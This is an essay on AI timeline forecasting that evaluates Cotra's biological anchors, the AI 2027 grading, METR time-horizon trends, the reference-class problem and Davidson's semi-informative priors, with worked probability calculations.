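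The evidence already counts against both of his outer scenarios. In the fast one, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left it is nowhere near doing so. In the slow one, AI can't significantly speed up AI research until the early 2030s, which is hard to believe now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code.

### How the critics fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, rejected Cotra's whole approach in the essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much an artificial system needs. Earlier estimates of this kind had tended to put AGI about thirty years away. In a passage quoted in Alexander's 2022 review, Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would publish another such estimate two years before the end of the world, and that it would still put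 AGI thirty years away. He also expected researchers to invent new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

Alexander thinks the second objection has mostly failed so far, because the main gains since 2020 have come from more computation and steadily better algorithms. The best candidate for a new method is the reasoning models of 2024, which do much more computation while working out an answer, but Alexander considers this too small a change to count. A defender of Yudkowsky could fairly reply that progress on long tasks sped up when these models appeared, and that Cotra's model does not account for that speedup.

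Yudkowsky's view of when AGI would arrive looks better. He argued that it would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would work sooner than Cotra expected or because researchers would find it too slow and invent something else. The first reason now looks more likely. But his forecasts are hard to grade because he gave few numbers. The clearest was an even-odds bet about 2030, which Alexander says was not entirely serious.

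The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly amounted to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue until computation was cheap enough. That objection matters less if AGI arrives before Moore's law ends, as Alexander expects. Nostalgebraist also made, almost in passing, the criticism that proved most accurate, which was that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

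Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, identified a related fault two years after the report came out. Cotra had used single values for the growth rates without allowing for error, so Hobbhahn thought the final distribution was too narrow. Alexander notes that the distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

### *AI 2027* and its grading

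Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote their forecast, *AI 2027*, as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. They worked forward one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next. In the story, OpenBrain's AI takes over coding and then research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing in 2024, but by publication 2027 was only his modal year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the date partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander, a co-author whose own median was later, suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

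This affects the grading because the group expected events to unfold more slowly than in the scenario. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication. Someone who expected the same events to take until the end of 2028, 45 months after publication, would have predicted progress at 73% of the scenario's pace.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months. The scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year later if growth in computation and staff slows as they expect.

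The figure depends on the averaging method. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computation, and they consider those less informative than predictions about what AI can do. This is reasonable, but the same people wrote the scenario, chose the measures and graded the predictions.

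OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Growth in computation was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

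Uplift, meaning how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help, was the measure closest to the scenario's central claim, and it was the furthest behind. The group itself estimated uplift at only about 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute this mainly to having lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Their explanation is fair, but the overall 65% still combines good results on revenue and data centers with a poor one on the mechanism that drives the scenario.

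Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents for everyday errands were available but not widely used, and coding agents had started to change programmers' work. But the leading American companies were within about two months of each other, whereas in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months.

A July 2026 note raised the overall pace to about 75%, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a range of 70% to 90% in August. They dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which may explain some of the increase. The August grading also found new misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, but this had not happened. A survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had not risen either.

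### Extrapolating time horizons

Several of these forecasts rely on one trend, the growth of AI's time horizon on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the nonprofit evaluator METR, introduced the usual version of this measure. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. It found that this length had been doubling about every seven months, or roughly tripling each year.

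Progress since then has been faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 about METR's revised set of tasks, puts the recent increase at about tenfold a year. It also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computation they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The pace had not slowed by November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again about tenfold a year, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

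The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Twenty months later, doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours, and doubling every 3.6 months to about 47. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks. If the results are comparable despite the different tasks, the rise from one hour to 27 is a doubling every 4.2 months. Extrapolating the original seven-month trend therefore gave a forecast that was much too low, even though the trend was well measured and did continue upward.

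The newer estimates are also less precise. Cotra had forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the measurement that quickly made 24 hours look too low, although her range had extended well above it. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, so few were left to show where it would start to fail. The completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guesses, because METR had not timed anyone doing them. November's figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so this doesn't show that the forecast was right.

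A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's task set, horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and a third to half as long on ordinary tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks might therefore have a horizon of 240 hours on the first kind and four to six hours on the second. The post reports that the expected ratio for the first kind had been about four, not 20.

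Some research tasks have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that METR added in November. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people often share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, although it is based on software engineering tasks. The trend is good evidence about software engineering, but it is still unclear how far it extends to choosing a research direction, which may be the most important question for forecasts of self-improving AI.

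### Revisions in both directions

Forecasting a date from a trend requires a judgment about what level is enough, even if the trend is measured perfectly. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo at first thought this would require completing three-year tasks with 80% success. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered that to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With task length doubling every four months, this change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

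The group's forecasts, which had become later during 2025, moved the other way in 2026. These are the median dates for the Automated Coder:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the group added two methods that don't depend on time horizons, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The simplest form of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But he thought the current uplift could be as low as 1.04, in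 which case reaching 20 would take 44 months, until spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, but their agreement is less reassuring because he had supplied the estimates for each of them.

The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the company was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, it had been the measure furthest behind. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this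 only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Either the model was badly overconfident or METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his timelines a lot. He became only moderately more inclined to expect runaway progress after AI research is fully automated, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

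### Correct inputs with wrong dates, and the reverse

In Cotra's model, the date depends on how much more effective compute AI needs and how fast effective compute grows. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, setting the requirement ten times too high makes the date 1.8 years too late. An error in the growth rate changes how long each of the twelve orders of magnitude of growth takes. Cutting the requirement about 300,000-fold would have brought the date forward as much as correcting the growth rate does. Cotra gave the requirement most of her attention and a wide range of values, but she reviewed the growth rate only briefly and used a single central rate, even though it mattered more.

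Todd made a milder version of this error in his forecasts that proved too low. In 2025 he argued that four sources of progress, including larger training runs and reinforcement learning, would all keep working through 2028. So far they have, but he still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

A model can therefore be worth keeping even if its date was wrong. Crox could replace the inputs that had failed and keep the rest, which nobody can do with a date that came from intuition. But a wrong date is a good reason to distrust a narrow range, especially when the builder has fixed a growth rate based on one or two comparisons.

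A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reasons, which is harder to notice. In Crox's rerun, Davidson's old growth rates with the lower requirement give 2032 for full automation, and the measured growth rates with the old requirement give late 2034. If full automation came in 2032, the first version would look better even though its growth rates were wrong. Similarly, Yudkowsky's scepticism about the 2050s has held up well, but on Alexander's reading, the new methods he expected have not appeared.

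Grading old forecasts against newer ones before the event happens is also unreliable, because the newer forecasts can change. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, an AI slightly more capable than the Automated Coder. Lifland distrusted the model and chose 2030 as his own forecast. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked more accurate. Less than three months later, he expected a system considerably more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027.

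## The argument over which past cases count as similar

Most of the models above extrapolate trends within AI, whereas the outside view starts from similar past cases. Seymour Fox could compare Kahneman's textbook team with other curriculum teams, but transformative AI has no equally obvious set of similar cases, and the choice of set can decide the forecast. Philosophers studied this difficulty, called the reference-class problem, long before anyone applied it to AI.

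### The problem in general

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century with an imaginary man called John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. The question is whether Smith will live another year. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and all three figures can be correct.

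When one class lay inside another, Venn preferred the narrower one, as long as it had enough cases to give a steady average. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this a rule. *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes his example, a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis, and his answer: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics." If records exist for forty-year-olds with tuberculosis, they are a better guide than records for all forty-year-olds or all tuberculosis patients.

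The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap and nobody has statistics for the overlap. Venn imagined that nine out of ten English people are worse off for living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis) benefit. If the figures came from 1,000 English visitors and 1,000 consumptive ones, with 50 people in both groups, those 50 could all be among the 100 English visitors who benefited, or all among the 100 consumptives who didn't. The data therefore allow any success rate from 0% to 100% for English consumptives. Venn would have judged such a person's chances by the disease rather than the nationality, but he recognized that this requires medical knowledge that the figures don't contain.

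Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that a reasonable conclusion is often possible even without data on the overlap. This requires a further assumption. For example, if half of all visitors benefit, and nationality and illness affect the outcome independently, the two figures cancel out and the man's chance is 50%. But independence is a claim about how nationality and illness affect health, so assuming it again goes beyond the two statistics.

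"Reliable" is also vague. Each narrowing of the class leaves fewer cases, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't set a minimum number. The narrowest possible class contains only the case in question, whose outcome isn't known yet.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem remains even if we treat probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency instead of a frequency. A degree of belief about Smith's survival still depends on which facts about him the believer takes into account, and a physical tendency depends on which features of his situation one specifies. Some interpretations avoid the problem, such as the view that any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, but only because they provide no guidance on what to believe. A forecaster who rejects all reference classes and states a probability for AGI has still decided which facts are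 relevant.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that the problem eases when someone makes many predictions at once, as an insurer does, but that statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case. The arrival of transformative AI is one such case.

### Where the method works

Forecasting from past cases has its best record with ordinary projects. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described a "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they remember earlier ones running late. Engineers, for example, underestimated repair times at power stations. Planners often make this mistake even when they are penalized for being too optimistic.

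Part of the explanation is that small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If ten such problems are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who considers them one at a time sees only unlikely events, but how long past buildings took reflects the combined risk, including problems nobody thought of.

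Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to ignore what they knew about the case. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. Shown two manuscripts, the publisher can pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn this into a rough measure of predictability, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and move that fraction of the way from the average to the publisher's estimate:

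4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

A publisher who picked correctly only half the time would score zero and should forecast the average, 4,000. Both inputs are missing for transformative AI, because there is no agreed average to start from and nobody has a record of ranking such events correctly.

They also acknowledged the method's limits. They listed the date of an effective cure for leukemia among problems that are "essentially unique", where an expert has to rely on the details of the case. In long-term forecasting, they wrote, directly relevant data are always missing because the outcomes lie in the distant future. Their partial remedy was to forecast a different quantity, such as how far a product will go over budget instead of what it will cost to develop. Two new products with very different development costs may still go over budget to a similar degree.

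Flyvbjerg and others later collected the project data this requires. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles on the method and reports average cost overruns of 73% for IT projects, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. In most of the comparisons it describes, forecasts from such records were more accurate than conventional ones. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found this for 420 completed buildings in Turkey. Fridgeirsson saw no clear reason to adopt the method for transport projects in Iceland, perhaps because estimates there were already fairly accurate. After Britain made the method mandatory for major projects in 2003, average overruns fell from 38% to 5%. Some of that drop is automatic, since a larger budget is harder to exceed, but a good forecast should also produce a budget close to the final cost.

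Some critics think overruns come mostly from complexity and honest error rather than optimism. The cause matters a lot for preventing overruns but less for forecasting them, because forecasters can estimate the size of the usual error from past overruns whatever its cause, provided the cause doesn't change.

With this much data, planners can check whether to split a class. Among 258 transport projects in Flyvbjerg's data, average cost overruns were 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The differences were statistically significant, so each type deserves its own class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* quotes the American Planning Association, which in 2005 recommended reference class forecasting for "non-routine projects", alongside traditional forecasts. A tunnel may be non-routine for the city building it but similar to dozens built elsewhere. Planners tend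 to overlook those earlier tunnels because they think their project is different, a mistake Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias.

### The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson

People who say that AI is unlike any earlier technology may be making the same mistake. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, says the fundamental question is whether AI is "normal". Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue that it is, and group it with electricity, the car and the internet. ITIF's *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from a Washington think tank, points out that the great technological advances of the past two centuries did not cause widespread job losses or social instability. ITIF accepts that this record would be much less reassuring if AI were unlike those technologies, so the record can't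 also be the evidence that AI is like them.

Yudkowsky rejected arguments of this kind many years earlier. He accepts that past cases are a good guide to how long Christmas shopping will take, because the forecaster has a dozen examples and the new case differs from them no more than they differ from one another. But he argues that for events twenty years away there may be a hundred classes of past cases to choose from, and that choosing one assumes the conclusion. He calls debates over which to choose "reference class tennis". In *Foom Debate, Again*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him complaining that Hanson always compares AI with the farming and industrial revolutions, while Kurzweil compares it with whatever improves at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky would rather discuss how a particular design would work.

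Yudkowsky's condition explains well why the method succeeds with buildings. Applying it to AI requires a way to measure how different two cases are, and that depends on the question. Two dams can differ in size, rock and climate and still go over budget for the same reasons. AI may be an ordinary case for predicting whether a company will meet an announced deadline, but a very unusual one for predicting what will happen to wages once machines can do every job. The condition therefore excludes fewer classes than he suggests, though it probably excludes the ones people most want to use.

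Defenders of forecasting from past cases can point to some long-range successes. People have repeatedly feared that shortages of coal, food or oil would end economic growth, often with convincing details, and anyone who expected growth of 2% or 3% a year to continue did better. Yudkowsky's counterexamples include nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, all of which would have looked unlikely to someone relying on precedent. Both sides can add examples, so the examples don't show which method is better. Tetlock's 25-year study is closer to a fair test. His forecasters beat the base-rate rule, so the details helped, but they were choosing among countries that were already fairly comparable.

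Hanson denies that he has one true analogy. He and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether AI could improve itself explosively. As Hanson describes it, Yudkowsky claimed that a cheap, unnoticed AI could become powerful enough in about a weekend to take over the world. That would be a sudden, lasting rise in the growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson counts three earlier rises like this, which came with humans, farming and industry, and treats them as weak evidence about how often they happen. Many dozens of other factors came and went without causing one. He grants that an AI able to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but doubts that one more would be enough to cause another rise.

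He also argues that untested theories deserve less trust. Economists have tested their concepts of growth on many real economies, whereas Yudkowsky had invented new ones that had never been used to predict anything. Hanson thinks people should rely mainly on the tested concepts until they can observe substantial self-improvement by AI.

This is a good reason not to be confident in Yudkowsky's theory. It is a weaker reason to trust the alternative, because economists tested their concepts on economies where people did the research, and the dispute is about what happens when machines do it. Hanson also claims that such events are rare. If his "many dozens" means 60, three successes give a base rate of 5%. Yudkowsky counts only changes in the basic process that produces new designs, and his main examples are the start of natural selection and the arrival of humans. Both had enormous effects,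 so his base rate is 100%. Hanson fairly replies that this rate depends on Yudkowsky's judgment of what is "basic", but his own rate depends just as much on what he counts as a factor.

If METR's finding that AI had greatly accelerated progress at Anthropic is accurate, it is the sort of observation Hanson was asking for. The reported acceleration took place at one of the world's largest AI developers after years of visible progress, so it bears little resemblance to the scenario in which an unnoticed project takes over in a weekend.

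### Dropping the term or using several classes

Some of the confusion comes from the term "outside view". Kokotajlo was once enthusiastic about it, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) he proposed that people stop using it. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he had since heard it used for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, adding years to offset other people's optimism, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. People had called Cotra's biological anchors model both an outside view and an inside view. By his rough guess, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The other methods may be sound, but people who call them outside views are crediting them with evidence that supports only reference-class forecasting.

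Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which can rest on fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, Hanson's three growth jumps and a comparison between AI and electricity are both analogies. Such analogies may still be informative, but the good results of reference class forecasts for Turkish buildings are not evidence that they are.

One reviewer objected that the broader meaning is also useful, and that a ban goes too far because people could ask each other what they mean. Kokotajlo called this sensible but still supported the ban. Another reader kept using both terms to distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms, without assuming that either is better.

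*Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim, 2020), written by a superforecaster, argues for consulting several classes and points out that choosing any class already requires a model of the world. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, a forecaster could use North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68; Kim's brother, father and grandfather, who died at 46, 70 and 82; or dictators. The most relevant class may be dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear program, but Kim is its only member. Manheim guessed that Hanson would compare AI with supposedly revolutionary technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. AI has since attracted an enormous amount, so it no longer belongs to that class.

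Averaging across classes is reasonable for a forecaster who doesn't know which is best. Equal weight on two classes that imply 5% and 45% gives 25%. But the average depends on which classes the forecaster happened to think of, and history shared by two classes shouldn't count twice. One reader offered $100 to anyone who could solve the problem of choosing between classes. Manheim doubted that better weights would solve it. He gave the example of Tesla's share price, which stood at $1,800 after spending most of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, so its past levels were useless for prediction. Once a forecaster models the price as a random walk, the useful history is how much such prices move, and the choice of companies to include matters less. Kahneman and Tversky similarly switched from costs to overruns. In both cases, an idea about causes determined which records to consult.

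### Testing a reference class

These arguments suggest five tests that can separate a useful class from a merely convenient one.

- The forecaster chose it before knowing its base rate. Otherwise anyone can search a hundred classes for one that agrees with them.
- Its definition doesn't depend on the outcome. A list of technologies that changed the world can't show how often technologies do so.
- It includes the failures. If Fox had remembered only the curriculum teams that finished, he would have left out 40% of them.
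- Its members share the causes that matter for the outcome, which is why Venn cared more about lungs than birthplace.
- Its rate has been stable. Even insurance tables can fail here. Venn noted that if consumptive Englishmen learned they would get better terms for Madeira by applying as consumptives, they would do so, and the tables would no longer describe the people applying.

The table applies the tests to two classes. One is ITIF's "great technological advances", used to forecast whether HLMI would cause mass unemployment. The other is the set of milestones from the 2016 researcher survey, used to forecast whether AI will reach similar milestones by the researchers' median dates.

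| Test | Great technological advances | 2016 survey milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen before the answer was known | No, since everyone knows that employment survived | Yes, Grace's team wrote the list in 2016 |
| Defined without the outcome | Doubtful, as "great advance" is partly a verdict on the results | Yes |
| Failures included | No, harmful and abandoned inventions are missing | Yes, Levermore scored the misses too |
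| Shared causes | No, workers used to move to tasks that machines did worse, and HLMI would leave no such tasks | Partly, since advances in language models helped with text and code but not much with robots |
| Stable rate | Yes, so far | Doubtful, because progress has sped up |

The first class is a much better comparison for questions about today's AI tools, which still leave people plenty to do. The second is better for its purpose but gives only a rough answer. Researchers had given eight milestones at least even odds, and four were reached in time, which suggests about even odds for the next one. With only eight cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%, and even that range assumes the milestones were independent, which they weren't. The class also contains nothing close to an economic transformation.

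### "AI was over-hyped before"

A fair forecast from the record of past expectations about AI would include all of them and count how many were too high. Many people instead dismiss current expectations because earlier ones turned out to be hype. As usually stated, this use of a reference class fails the second test, because "hype" means exaggerated expectations, so past AI hype has a 100% failure rate by definition.

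There are very few past cases if each case is a whole period of optimism. Muehlhauser's history contains one real wave of over-optimism about human-level AI, or two if the expert-systems boom counts. Counting individual forecasts gives many more cases, but whether they were too optimistic depends on who made them. Most of the predictions that jessicata graded were too optimistic, while the forecasts from the 2021 and 2022 contests and the dates surveyed researchers gave for mathematics were mostly too cautious. Past over-optimism is therefore some reason to doubt a company head who promises AGI next year, but very little reason to doubt the median of a survey.

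The causes of forecasting errors may also have changed. Early researchers probably went wrong partly because they soon saw computers do a few things that people find hard, such as proving theorems, and expected the rest to follow. Anyone who now concludes from AI's success in mathematics that robots will soon be wiring houses could be repeating that error. Forecasters who expected the success in mathematics to come later than it did made nearly the opposite error, because they assumed that tasks people find hard would also be hard for machines.

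Over-hyped technologies can still arrive, as the computer chess champion Simon predicted did, thirty years late. If the hype argument is sound, it is a reason to expect a later date, but estimating how much later requires other evidence.

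## Base rates from past research projects, with a worked calculation

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson estimates when AGI will arrive, using records of how long some other ambitious research goals took. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. He imagines a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that is usually considered the start of AI research. Every year since then, the forecaster has learned how much effort went into AI and whether AGI had arrived, but nothing about what AI could do.

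The result is a prior, a probability to start from before looking at other evidence. Davidson calls it "semi-informative" because it uses a little information, such as how long other technologies took. His central estimates are 8% by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the 2060 figure as about 13%. The ranges are wide, at 1% to 18% for 2036, 3% to 25% for 2060 and 5% to 35% for 2100.

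### Laplace's rule and its generalization

A simple way to forecast from a run of identical results comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how confident someone who knows nothing about astronomy should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, after seeing it rise on each of N days. Counting only past results gives 100%, even after three days, which is too confident. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance is equally likely at the start. The answer is then (N + 1) / (N + 2), as if the person had seen two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

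For AGI, each year is a trial, and all 64 trials between 1956 and the end of 2020 failed. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes one success in 66 trials, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

Davidson considers this much too high because the rule starts with one imaginary success and only one imaginary failure. A forecaster using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. He therefore replaces the single imaginary failure with k − 1 imaginary failures. The first trial then has a 1/k chance of success, and after n real failures the next trial has a 1/(n + k) chance.

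To get the chance of success over several years, start with the chance that all of them fail. The next trial fails with probability (n + k − 1)/(n + k), the one after that with probability (n + k)/(n + k + 1), and so on. When we multiply m of these fractions together, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + k − 1)/(n + m + k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 gives the rule:

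chance of success within m more trials = m / (n + m + k − 1).

At the start (n = 0), the chance of success reaches exactly 50% after k − 1 trials. A forecaster who chooses k = 300 in 1956 is therefore giving a 50% chance that AGI takes longer than 299 years. The table compares the first 16 years of trying with the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, for which n = 64 and m = 16.

| k | Chance of success in the first 16 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
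|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 94% | 20% |
| 100 | 14% | 9% |
| 300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The last column matches Davidson's results of 20%, 8.9%, 4.2% and 1.5%. The failures greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the estimate of someone who expected AGI to take a thousand years. On this model, the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for decades is a good one against great optimism, but it can't justify a figure as low as 1.5%. That figure comes almost entirely from expecting in advance that AGI would take many centuries.

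The rule also assumes only one imaginary success. A forecaster who is surer of the first-trial probability, and so learns less from each failure, would use more imaginary successes while keeping that probability at 1/k. With v imaginary successes, the chance for the next trial after n failures is 1/(k + n/v). If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then after 100 failures it falls to 1/200 when v is 1, to 1/110 when v is 10, and to 1/1100 when v is 0.1. Davidson finds the last two unreasonable and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. The choice within that range makes little difference. At k = 300, the chance of success by 2036 is 4.2% when v is 1 and 3.6% when v is 0.5.

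### Choosing k from past projects

Nearly everything therefore depends on k, which has to come from reference classes. Davidson uses four:

| Reference class | Implied chance of success in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
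| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list fails one test of a good reference class because it leaves out unsuccessful projects. He tries to correct for this with a cautious estimate, which implies a 25% chance of success within the first hundred years.

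The figure for transformative technologies assumes that only two have ever appeared. The class of technologies under development in 2020 serves as a check on the method. Davidson counts about ten transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build that year. If the method gave each a high chance of being developed, it would predict several upheavals in the next few decades, which he doesn't expect.

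He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, and if he had to pick one value, he would choose about 1/300. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction moves the chance by 2036 from 4% to about 2% or 9%. Epoch AI's visual guide, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance by 2036 that follows from 1/300.

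### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year may be a poor unit for counting trials, because far more people work on AI now than in the 1950s. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. He uses a percentage because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. On this definition, going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 takes as many trials as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

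He assumes that 1/300 a year would be right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that pace AI research gets through about two and a half typical years of growth in each calendar year, so the 64 past years count as 159 and the next 16 count as 40. The rule then gives

40 / (159 + 40 + 299) = 8%,

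or twice the figure for calendar years.

A third definition counts every 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson starts from what one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3, the amount had grown by nearly 18 orders of magnitude. He expected another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 6.3 if it cost $100 billion. He also assumed that one doubling of total research is worth about five doublings of computation. Converting everything into typical years of research gives this comparison, all with k = 300:

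| What counts as a trial | Trials by 2020 | Trials in 2021–2036 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 4% |
| Research, growing 11% a year | 159 | 40 | 8% |
| Computation, $100 million training run by 2036 | 193 | 37 | 7% |
| Computation, $100 billion training run by 2036 | 193 | 69 | 12% |

The report's own figures are the same to the nearest percent, except for 13% in the last row.

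Fast growth in research raises the chance less than one might expect, because it also increases the number of past failures. If research has always grown at the same rate, the chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high that rate is. The chance rises most when growth speeds up, because the coming years then contain an unusually large share of all the effort ever made.

This has probably happened with computation. If the largest training runs kept growing at the 3.6-fold annual rate Epoch AI measured from 2020 through 2026, they grew as much in six years as they do in sixteen under the $100 million scenario. Ten more years at that pace would put the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2036 at about 10%, compared with 2.6% when each trial is a calendar year. Such growth may not last, but the choice of trial unit matters more now than it did in 2021.

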